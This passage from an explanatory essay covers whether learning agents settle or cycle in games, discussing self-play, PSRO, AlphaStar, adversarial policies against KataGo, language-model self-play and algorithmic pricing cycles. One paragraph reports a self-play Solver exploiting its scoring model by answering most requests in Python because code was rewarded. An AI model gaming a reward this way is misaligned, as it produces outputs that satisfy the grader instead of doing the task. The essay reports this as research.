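
Each term is what player i would gain at b by switching to the action it uses in a while the other players keep theirs. If the sum is zero or negative for every choice of a and b, the set attracts under the replicator equation.

This is because the probability of any profile a, the product of the players' probabilities for their parts of it, grows at a rate equal to the average of Φ(b, a) over the profiles b in current play. When play is close to the closed set, nearly all of those profiles lie inside it. If Φ(b, a) is never positive when b is inside the set and a is outside, the profiles inside cannot make the probability of any outside profile grow. The full proof must also handle sums that are exactly zero.

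Shapley's game passes the test for every c between 0 and 1. If the outside profile is rock–rock and the inside one is paper–scissors, the row player would gain 1 − c by switching to rock and the column player would lose 1 − c, so the sum is zero. If the inside profile is rock–paper instead, only the column player would have to switch, at a loss of 1. The three-player game fails the test because, at Front–Left–Top, the first player would lose 1 by switching to Back and the third would gain 10 by switching to Bottom, so the sum is 9.

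A set can fail this test and still attract. Abbadi and colleagues give a two-player example in which the sum reaches 2, yet the set is stable because it consists of everything the players can do using only some of their actions. Nobody has yet found a simple condition on the payoffs that identifies exactly the sets where learning can end up.

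## Does self-play settle?

Self-play settles if training can reach an agent that beats all the others. If the agents beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, training can cycle forever even though every new version beats the one before. Self-play made Go programs far stronger than any human, but they still lose to specially trained opponents that amateurs can beat. Researchers who apply self-play to language models have mostly measured benchmark scores, which can rise whether or not the model's play is cycling.

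### Training against the latest copy

In the simplest form of self-play, the developer freezes the current agent, trains a new one until it beats the frozen copy, then repeats the process with the new agent as the opponent. The learner always faces an opponent of about its own strength, which matters because an agent learns little from lopsided games. Under the Elo model, the standard rating system in chess, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in strength. The slope of that curve determines the strength of the training signal, and it is about 25 times smaller for an agent that wins 99% of its games than for one that wins half.

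In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play relies on transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats the latest version should also beat all the earlier ones. The training reward can't show whether this is true. When a model plays itself in a zero-sum game, one copy wins what the other loses, so the average reward is zero whether the model is improving, cycling or staying the same.

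### Strength and what it leaves out

Balduzzi and colleagues split the results between agents into a part that strength explains and a part that it doesn't. Let m(v, w) be the average margin by which agent v beats agent w, so that m(w, v) = −m(v, w). An agent's strength is its average margin against all n agents, including a zero against itself:

f(v) = (1/n) Σ_w m(v, w)

The remainder is whatever the difference in strength fails to explain:

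r(v, w) = m(v, w) − [f(v) − f(w)]

The strengths average zero, because every win for one agent is a loss for another. So the average of f(v) − f(w) over all opponents w is f(v), which is also the average of m(v, w), and the remainder averages zero for every agent. Balduzzi and colleagues call f(v) − f(w) the transitive part and the remainder the cyclic part. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others. The theorem also covers infinitely many agents, such as all possible settings of a neural network, if we replace the sum with an integral.

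This is another form of the split into potential and harmonic parts. Suppose two players each choose an agent for a match, and each player's payoff is their agent's margin. In the transitive part, a player who switches from v to v′ gains f(v′) − f(v), whichever agent w the opponent has chosen. The sum f(v) + f(w) rises by the same amount, so it is a potential.

For the remainder, add up everything the first player could gain by leaving the pair (v, w):

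Σ_v′ [r(v′, w) − r(v, w)] = −n · r(v, w)

The first term is zero because the remainders against any one agent sum to zero. Likewise, the second player's possible gains add up to +n · r(v, w). The two totals cancel at every pair, so the game is uniform harmonic by definition.

The cyclic part can be nonzero even when the agents have a clear ranking and there is no cycle. Suppose three agents follow the Elo model exactly, and each step up in strength gives a 73% chance of winning. The strongest then beats the weakest 88% of the time. The cyclic part is zero if we measure margins as the log-odds of winning, but about 0.03 in every match if we measure them as the winning probability minus ½.

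### Three agents

Let agents 1, 2 and 3 have strengths 0, 1 and 2. Add a rock-paper-scissors effect in which agent 1 gets an extra c against agent 2, agent 2 gets an extra c against agent 3, and agent 3 gets an extra c against agent 1. The margins are

m(3, 2) = 1 − c, m(2, 1) = 1 − c, m(3, 1) = 2 + c

| c | 3's margin over 2 | 2's margin over 1 | 3's margin over 1 | Potentialness | Equilibrium weights of agents 1, 2, 3 |
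|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.03, 0.94, 0.03 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.33 | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 |

When c is below 1, agent 3 beats both others, so self-play ends at agent 3 from any starting agent. When c is above 1, agent 1 loses only to agent 3, agent 3 only to agent 2, and agent 2 only to agent 1. Replacing each agent with one that beats it then repeats the cycle 1, 3, 2, 1 forever.

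A developer who tested each version only against its predecessor would see every new version win. Testing against the version two back would reveal the cycle, since agent 2 beats agent 3 but loses to agent 1. Ranking the agents by average margin would not reveal it, because the averages are −1, 0 and 1 for every c. Agent 3 therefore ranks first even when c is large enough that it loses to agent 2.

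When the agents form a cycle, each one's equilibrium weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Agents 1, 2 and 3 therefore have weights of (c − 1)/(3c), (c + 2)/(3c) and (c − 1)/(3c). When c rises just above 1, the equilibrium jumps from agent 3 to almost entirely agent 2, which is neither the strongest nor the weakest. An opponent can exploit agent 2 only by playing agent 1, which gains very little and risks a heavy loss to agent 3.

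Potentialness here is 1/(1 + c), so the cycle begins when potentialness is exactly ½. This is because the strengths are evenly spaced. With strengths of 0, ½ and 2, the cycle begins at c = 1.5, where potentialness is 0.41.

As in Matching Pennies with a second copy of tails, the split depends on how many copies of each agent we count. At c = 2, counting agent 2 four times and the others once each makes every agent's average margin zero, so the game is purely cyclic. For every c above 1, some weighting of the agents makes the game harmonic, so two players who use continuous-time exponential weights to learn which agent to send circle forever. If c is below 1, they settle on agent 3.

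### Circling while improving

Neural networks change gradually instead of jumping between three fixed agents. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and agent v = (v₁, v₂) has a margin of v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ over agent w = (w₁, w₂). An agent that trains against a copy of itself by gradient steps spirals outwards to the edge of the disc, as the players do in the game with losses xy and −xy. It never gets better on average.

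Now suppose each agent also has a skill h, and the margin is k(h_v − h_w) plus the disc-game margin. Self-play then raises h at every step while the agent's style circles the disc. In a disc of radius 1, style changes the margin by at most 1 point, so a new version beats every old one whose skill is lower by more than 1/k. Only versions of similar skill can form cycles. Self-play can therefore make a lot of progress even in a game with a substantial cyclic part.

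### Why it worked in Go and chess

Go and chess suit self-play partly because both players see the whole board. Such games always have an optimal strategy that needs no randomness, so a perfect player would not lose a match in which the players alternate who moves first. Cycles can exist only among imperfect players. Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles are common in games where players move at the same time or hide information, such as poker and the video game StarCraft.

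Tree search also helps self-play settle. KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains its network to predict the moves it chooses after looking ahead, as AlphaZero did. It can therefore improve by calculating further as well as by learning its opponent's habits. Self-play would also be more likely to settle if, as a 2020 hypothesis proposes, real games become more transitive as skill rises.

Self-play did worse in games that Balduzzi and colleagues chose for their strong cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides 10 coins among three areas and wins by having more coins in most of them. The split 4–3–3 loses to 5–5–0, which loses to 6–2–2, which loses to 4–3–3. Self-play lost to all three population methods they tried. The comparison was somewhat unfair because self-play entered only its final agent. When self-play could use all its past agents, it was still the worst in a second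 game but slightly beat two of the three methods in Blotto.

### Weaknesses that remain in Go programs

Cycles persist in Go even at superhuman strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders that a human would avoid, but it lost to human amateurs. KataGo easily beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle.

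More search reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

KataGo's weaknesses also changed during training. An attack that worked on the latest version often failed on a much earlier one, and vice versa. So self-play removed some weaknesses while others appeared or remained.

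KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. After more training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of its games with a slight variation on the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was the developers' own, after more than twice as much of this special training. A new attacker still won 91% of its games against it at a moderate level of search. In the second, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced the usual type of neural network with a transformer.

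The arms race between attackers and defenders neither cycled nor settled. In a cycle, old opponents would start winning again, but each side usually beat all the earlier versions of the other. The last attacker still won 42% of its games when the last defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute and without meeting the intermediate defenders, won 81% when the defender searched fewer positions.

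The last attacker beat defenders that some attackers in the middle rounds had done badly against, so those earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defender is robust.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. They inferred this by elimination, since the weakness appears in several Go programs and with both types of network, but they have not shown it directly. In terms of the skill-and-style example, the attacker has very little skill but a style that self-play never produces.

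### What a test for cycling looks like

The direct test is to save versions from throughout training and play them all against one another. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) did this for agents that learned a simulated form of badminton, using 30 versions from one training run and 200 rallies per pairing. Later versions usually won, but some results depended more on the pairing than on strength. Progress tended to level off when the agents trained mainly against recent versions, which Ding thinks may have taught them a narrow style.

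Some of the exceptions may be due to chance. Over 200 rallies, two equally good agents will differ from an even score by more than 7 percentage points in about one pairing in 20, and there were 435 pairings. Evidence of a cycle would require three or more agents that each beat the next, with the last beating the first, all by margins too large to be luck.

The test can also miss cycles that involve agents nobody has trained. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness only when they trained an opponent to look for one.

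### Language models

Self-play for language models covers several arrangements. *SPADE* (2026) notes that sparse rewards and open-ended text make self-play harder than in board games.

The closest case to traditional self-play is a model that plays text games against itself. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another model to write 26 new two-player zero-sum games and added them to the three from *SPIRAL*. They trained small models first to imitate a larger model's play and then by self-play. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play. Across four models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points, so where the total gain was large, most of it came from imitation.

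Li and colleagues also tested the model on 54 unfamiliar variants. It won 42.5% of its series against a fixed opponent, compared with 39.7% before self-play. With 702 series, a difference that small could be chance. The model also won 62.7% of its series against a model trained on the three *SPIRAL* games, but that result compares two training methods and provides little evidence about whether later versions of either model would beat earlier ones.

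Models trained only on the three *SPIRAL* games drew 7–13% of their games at the start of training and 25–31% at the end. This increase is consistent with the models settling in Tic-Tac-Toe, which perfect players always draw, but two copies can also draw because neither tries anything the other can't handle. Plain self-play could well cycle in another of the three games, a small version of poker whose equilibrium requires bluffing at random.

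Benchmark scores can also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cycling. When Li and colleagues used an older way of estimating which moves had helped, the score of Qwen3-4B-Base was below its starting point for most of the run and then recovered. They attribute this to the estimates being unreliable, since each game variant came up only a few times.

In a second arrangement, one model both sets tasks and solves them. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. They prompted the model to act as a Challenger, which earns more when the answers score badly, and as a Solver, which earns more when they score well. Some runs of this zero-sum version degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the Solver answered most requests in Python because the model that scored the answers rewarded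 code.

To remedy this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added that rating to both players' rewards. If R is the Solver's original reward and Q is the rating, the Solver now gets Q + R and the Challenger gets Q − R. This adds a game of common interest to a zero-sum game. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but their experiments don't show whether the shared reward steadied the dynamics or just discouraged nonsense.

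A judge compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Against itself, the original would win a third of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses. Self-play with the quality rating won 40.6% of the time, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on existing data, at 40.9%. When self-play followed ordinary training, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the quality rating and fell to 40.0% without it. The experiments did not compare successive versions with one another. A test could have an old and a new version set tasks for each other, and take the difference between the two Solvers' scores as the margin.

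In *π-Play* (2026), a model also learns from tasks it generates, with a teacher that sees extra information. Benchmark scores rose strongly in the first of three rounds and then levelled off, and one model's total slipped from 250 to 249.7. The plateau could mean that play settled, or that it kept changing in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

A third arrangement, called SPIN, trains a model to prefer human-written answers to those of its own previous version. The human answers stay fixed, so the model's target doesn't move as it learns. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that the model's average benchmark score peaked at the second round and then declined. The paper attributes this to a loss of training signal rather than to instability between players. SPIN rewards the gap between the two kinds of answer, and once the model's answers match the human ones, that gap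 is zero whatever the model does. The paper's alternative method scores the two kinds of answer separately and did not show the same decline.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) comes closer to testing for cycling. It trained a language model against frozen copies of itself in a repeated game between a seeker and a hider, and scored several versions against fixed opponents. In one run, the scores rose and fell instead of improving steadily. The final version easily beat a simple rule that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but it lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles.

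In another run, the researchers replaced the frozen copy after every 75 updates. The seeker's average lead over its own copy in 50 rounds grew from 6.8 to 17 points. If both roles had been at equilibrium throughout, that lead would have stayed constant apart from chance, so the model was out of equilibrium for at least part of the run. Three stages of training are too few to tell whether it was cycling or still settling.

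## Does training a population of agents prevent cycling?

Training against a population can prevent cycling if developers keep every old agent and train each new one to beat the right mixture of them. In a finite game, this process must end at an equilibrium if training always finds a better response when one exists. The equilibrium may be a mixture of agents rather than a single best one, and reaching it can take a very long time.

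### A loop that cannot repeat itself

Under self-play, a new agent has to beat only the latest one, so training can return to a strategy it abandoned earlier. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeats four steps:

1. Play all the agents in the population against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
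2. Treat the choice of agent as a game, and compute an equilibrium mixture of agents.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against opponents picked at random from that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

The opponents stay fixed during step 3, so it is an ordinary training problem with one learner.

Take the three agents that made self-play cycle, with c = 2: agent 1 beats agent 2 by 1 point, agent 2 beats agent 3 by 1, and agent 3 beats agent 1 by 4. Starting from agent 2, PSRO stops in the third round:

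| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | agent 2 only | agent 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | agent 1 only | agent 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | nobody wins | 0 |

The loop can't repeat itself because the mixture is an equilibrium among the agents already in the population. None of them can gain against it, so any agent that does must be new. A finite game has finitely many pure strategies, so eventually no new agent can gain, and the mixture is then an equilibrium of the whole game. Brendan McMahan and others used this argument in 2003 for the double oracle algorithm, which computes exact best responses. PSRO trains its responses with reinforcement learning instead.

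The argument fails if developers discard agents that have no weight in the mixture. In the example, they would drop agent 2 in the second round and agent 1 in the third, and the loop would turn back into self-play.

The table also shows that progress need not be steady, since an opponent can win 1 point against the first mixture but 4 against the second. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that in the worst case, the amount an opponent can win grows until the last round. A variant called anytime PSRO avoids this problem by choosing the mixture that loses least to its strongest possible opponent, whether or not that opponent is in the population. In round 2, that mixture would be one third agent 1 and two thirds agent 2, and no opponent could win more than 2/3 of a point against it.

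### How long the loop can take

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives an example in which the loop is extremely slow. Two players each pick a number without seeing each other's choices, and the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply to any number is the next one up, so the loop climbs one number at a time. The players build their numbers from 20 binary digits, which allows about a million numbers. From a random start, the loop takes about 350,000 rounds on average.

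This game has no cycles because the higher number always wins, and in equilibrium both players pick the highest number. A training method that is guaranteed not to cycle can therefore still be slow. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice the loop often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to find strong strategies, even in games too large to write out.

The computation per round also grows. With 20 agents per player, the payoff table has 400 entries for two players and 3.2 million for five. Bighashdel and colleagues regard PSRO as impractical for very large numbers of players unless the game has special structure, such as symmetry.

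### Choosing the opponents

Several older methods are versions of the same loop with different mixtures. Putting all the weight on the latest agent gives a form of self-play, and weighting all past agents equally gives fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture may give some agents no weight, so the new agent never practises against them. To avoid this, Lanctot and colleagues gave every agent a minimum probability.

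One test of PSRO used a simple laser-tag game, in which agents score by hitting each other with a light beam. On the smallest map, pairs that had learned together scored 30.4 points between them. Pairs from separate training runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%, although the runs differed only in their random seed. On the largest map the loss was 72%. A parallel version of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%. On the smallest map, its agents scored slightly less against the opponents they had trained with (28.2) but much more against unfamiliar ones (26.6).

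In a small poker game, PSRO improved faster at first than Neural Fictitious Self-Play, but it levelled off further from equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues suspect this is because PSRO picks one agent at random for a whole game. Good poker requires players to randomise at individual decisions, including late ones.

PSRO can also stop while there is still plenty to learn. In the disc game, the agent at the centre ties with everyone, and so does some mixture of any three agents that surround the centre. Once the population contains three such agents, no agent can beat that mixture, so training stops, even if the three win only narrowly against one another.

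Balduzzi and colleagues proposed rectified Nash response to keep such a population growing. It trains each agent that has positive weight in the equilibrium against only the agents it beats or ties with. For example, rock practises against scissors and learns to win by more. Practising against paper would make it more like scissors, and the three agents would become more alike. In Colonel Blotto and a related game about attracting customers, this method produced stronger populations than fictitious play or ordinary PSRO for the same number of training calls. The comparison did not count the computation needed to fill in the payoff table.

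Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the rectified method can fill the population with specialists that each exploit one opponent. Training each agent only against opponents it beats or ties can also prevent it from finding a good strategy. Suppose we add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others by 0.3, while ordinary wins are worth 1. Ordinary PSRO finds it because it is the only action that beats an even mixture of the other three. Under the rectified method, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 on average against these two and the new action earns 0.3, so rock doesn't change. The same is true of paper and scissors, so training stops without finding the new action.

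### The AlphaStar league

The best-known use of population training is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II and published in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of 12 learners that all began by imitating human games:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to play well against everyone. They trained against past members of the league, most often those that beat them, and against one another.
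- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents. Their job was to expose weaknesses, so they did not have to be good all-round players.
- Six league exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The learners regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days. The developers also reset the exploiters from time to time so they would find new attacks.

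Smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| **All past versions equally** | 1143 | 69% |
| **Past versions, mostly the hardest** | 1273 | 70% |
| **Latest version only** | 1519 | 46% |
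| **Half latest, half hardest past versions** | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent, but it typically lost more often than not to some older version of itself, as happens in a cycle. Training equally against all past versions kept the agent from forgetting how to beat them but made it much weaker, probably because most old versions were too easy to beat. The half-and-half mixture avoided both problems.

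These experiments used only main agents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. Under the Elo formula, the 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the main agents trained without exploiters. A measure of how well the whole league held up against the other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

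To check for cycling in the full training run, Vinyals and colleagues computed an equilibrium mixture of all the players that existed at each point. The mixture gave most of its weight to recent players. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players dominated it. If training had cycled, old players would have kept or regained their weight.

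This is good evidence against cycling within the league, but it can't rule out weaknesses that no league member found. AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, but its opponents had little chance to study it because it played under anonymous accounts. Some top players still beat it easily with uncommon strategies.

### Do cycles thin out at the top?

How large a population must be to prevent cycling depends on how many strategies can form cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that in games people enjoy playing, this number is largest at middling skill, since there are few ways to play perfectly or lose to everyone but many ways to be mediocre. If height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies that form cycles, the game has the shape of a spinning top.

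"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very large cycles can exist among strategies of intermediate skill. Two Go programs could use their early moves to send each other a code number, look up the pair of numbers in a prearranged table, and then play so that the program listed there wins. This method can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it can produce a cycle of 47. Nobody plays like this, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would meet such cycles, or that cycles are smaller among the strongest strategies.

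Czarnecki and colleagues use Nash clustering to measure the width at each level of skill. They compute an equilibrium over all the agents and put every agent with positive weight in the first cluster. Then they remove those agents and repeat with the rest. If the agents can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, each cluster contains one agent. The three agents in the PSRO example form a single cluster.

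The number of opponents a population needs depends on the size of the clusters. If a population contains a whole cluster, any new agent that beats every member must belong to a higher cluster. Such an agent also beats the cluster's equilibrium mixture, which doesn't lose to any agent in the same cluster or a lower one. So a population as large as the widest cluster can be enough to keep improving, and a smaller one may be enough once the agents are past the wide clusters in the middle. This may explain why programs that start from human games or use search need fewer opponents. But developers generally can't find out how large the clusters are without exploring the whole game.

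"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" looked for the spinning-top shape in nine games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of it where making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. The StarCraft agents came from the AlphaStar league. Each of the other games had about 1,000 agents, made from search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. All nine games had the expected shape.

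They then simulated training with these agents. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the strongest agents in almost all experiments. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling.

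Colonel Blotto doesn't have the spinning-top shape either. Its clusters grow with skill, because a strong player must randomize over all the ways to assign its piles of coins to the areas. A tiny version of poker looked similar. So the hypothesis is doubtful for games that require unpredictable play, even though self-play is most likely to cycle in those games.

The choice of agents may also affect the shape. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the bottom looks narrow for StarCraft partly because every later agent trained to beat the first ones.

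### Human chess and xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion online games, sampled from them, and treated each narrow band of player ratings as one strategy. Clusters of strategies were largest, and three-way cycles most numerous, at ratings between 1300 and 1700. In simulated training on these data, populations that started with 50 or more strategies converged, which fits the fact that no cluster was much larger than 50.

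The method may exaggerate the effect. When two rating bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the Elo formula, which never produces a cycle. These gaps are probably most common among very strong and very weak players, because there are few such players, and filling them this way would make the top and bottom look narrower. Each rating band also averages many people with different styles, so 50 bands are not equivalent to 50 trained agents.

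*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used the same method on over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found most cycles at middling ratings. It also reports a cycle among three successive versions of a program trained by AlphaZero-style self-play. Such a cycle would be important evidence because xiangqi players see the whole board, but the support for it is weak. One version beat the next in only 54% of games, which could be chance if they played about 100, and the printed results for another pair contradict each other.

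The researchers then trained a program called JiangJun with a combination of PSRO and tree search. It beat the AlphaZero-style program in 85% of games. They also trained an attacker against each program to test for weaknesses. The attackers won 8% of games against JiangJun and 26% against the AlphaZero-style program. A stronger attacker might do better, as the experience with Go shows. To save computing power, JiangJun also discards the agent with the least weight, so the proof that PSRO cannot cycle doesn't apply to it.

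### Approximate responses and more than two players

The proof also assumes that training finds a better response whenever one exists. Reinforcement learning can miss one, and then the loop stops or adds a useless agent. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a mixture that nobody has beaten with the computing power available, though more computing power might still reveal a weakness.

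Most of the evidence comes from two-player zero-sum games, and recent refinements such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) still focus on them. In other games, the equilibrium in step 2 can be hard to compute. There may also be several equilibria, and a population that trains against one may never discover the others. One variant uses coarse correlated equilibria, which are easier to compute. Another ranks agents by where players would end up if they switched one at a time. It converges to something much like a sink equilibrium, so its solution can be a cycle.

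Newer work also tries to make training more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train new agents with less play. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the agents as readable code, which replaces neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

*PolicyEvolve* (2025) also has a language model write and revise programs that play a game. A program joins the shared pool once it wins more than 60% of its games against the pool. This is a weaker test than PSRO's. If the 60% is a plain average, a program can pass while losing to some members. An old strategy can even pass again. In a pool with one rock and two scissors, another rock would score 83%, counting ties as half a win. Developers could prevent this by weighting the opponents by their share in the pool's equilibrium.

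## Do markets of learning agents settle?

Some automated markets settle and others cycle, and buyers may do worse in the ones that settle. Bids in early search advertising repeatedly rose and crashed, while some automated prices on Amazon fall slowly and then jump. In simulations, learning programs often settle on prices far above the competitive level. Real markets provide only indirect evidence about learning, because the programs in them usually follow fixed rules or have workings that are not public.

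### Sawtooth bids in search advertising

Search engines auction the ad slots next to their results. Overture, which later became part of Yahoo, gave the top slot to the highest bidder and charged advertisers roughly what they had bid for each click. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, explain why such bids never come to rest. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another, and the minimum bid is $0.05:

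1. The first advertiser bids $0.60. The second bids $0.61 and takes the top slot.
2. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to $0.05, which still buys the second slot.
3. The second cuts its bid to $0.06, which still buys the top slot.
4. The first bids $0.07. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the second passes $0.60 again, and the first drops back to $0.05.

The cycle depends on step 2. As in an all-pay auction, a high losing bid wastes money, because the runner-up also pays for its clicks.

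Edelman and Ostrovsky had data on every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. Plotted over time, the bids formed a sawtooth pattern for most keywords most of the time. Overture's own bidding software, which did not learn from experience, contributed to this pattern. An advertiser set a maximum bid, and the software raised the bid by a cent whenever that would win a better slot and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing its slot.

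The cycle can reduce the search engine's revenue. If there is one slot and the price spends equal time at every level between $0.05 and $0.60, the average price is about $0.33, whereas a second-price auction would charge $0.60. The advertiser who values the slot most also holds it only half the time.

The loss in the real data is much less certain. Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with what it would have earned from an auction that makes honest bidding optimal. Revenue would have been about 7% higher for popular keywords, which had at least ten bidders on average, but 34% lower across all keywords. They consider the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders was growing. They also think the estimates are too low, because they used each advertiser's highest bid of the week as the value of a click, and the true value may be higher.

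By 2005 both Google and Yahoo had switched to rules closer to a second-price auction. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten search terms about every seven minutes for 12 days and found that the top ad typically changed after 14 minutes. But one advertiser kept the top slot for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky could see only the rankings, so they could not confirm that bids were still cycling.

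### Price cycles on Amazon

Sellers can produce the same pattern in reverse. They undercut each other until their margins vanish, then one of them resets to a high price and the undercutting resumes. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. In the textbook version, prices stay at the bottom for a while because each seller would rather wait for the other to raise its price first.

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by the economist Leon Musolff, studies merchants who use repricing software on Amazon. Many of them sell identical products, and Amazon features one offer per product page, usually a cheap one. According to Musolff, if a rival cuts its price by even 1%, a merchant loses more than half its demand there.

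The software offers two main rules. An undercutting rule prices one step below the rival, down to a floor. A resetting rule does the same but jumps to a high price when it reaches its floor. The table shows how the rules interact in a version of Musolff's model. The sellers have no costs and take turns setting prices in whole dollars, and at price p buyers purchase 20 − p units from the cheaper seller. Seller A uses the resetting rule and seller B uses the undercutting rule.

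| Turn | Move | Cheaper seller | That seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A resets from $6 to $16 | B, at $5 | $75 |
| **2** | B rises to $15 | B, at $15 | $75 |
| **3** | A cuts to $14 | A, at $14 | $84 |
| **4** | B cuts to $13 | B, at $13 | $91 |
| **5–11** | they undercut in turn, down to $6 | alternates | $84 to $100 |
| **12** | B cuts to $5 | B, at $5 | $75 |
| **13** | A resets to $16 again | B, at $5 | $75 |

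A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100 a turn. During the fall from $15 to $5, the lowest price on offer averages exactly $10. Over the whole cycle, the two sellers together earn an average of $89 a turn. A earns only $38 of that because it gives up a sale whenever it resets, but no other floor and ceiling would earn A more against B's rule. A resets well before the price falls to cost, so margins never vanish as they do in the textbook cycle.

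The cycle needs one seller of each kind. Musolff proves that two undercutters drive the price down to cost, and that two resetters do the same if the price steps are small. With several undercutters, a reset fails because they keep undercutting one another.

Merchants who start using repricing tools lower their prices by about 17%, and market prices fall by about 10%. But when a merchant adopts a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rise by 11.4%. Cycling was fairly rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one merchant with a repricing tool. Musolff used a strict definition, counting only runs of at least four cycles with seven or more steps each. By that definition, exactly one offer for a product was cycling 1.5% of the time. When at least one offer was cycling, a second was too in 35% of cases. A real cycle needs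 two sellers, so some of the cases with only one cycling offer are probably false alarms.

The data can't establish that cycling prices average the monopoly price. That result comes from the model and depends on the assumption that profit falls equally fast on either side of the monopoly price. The merchants also chose when to turn the software on, which makes its effect harder to isolate. The software does not learn, so any learning in this market is done by the merchants, who can switch from one rule to another.

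### When one seller is faster

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

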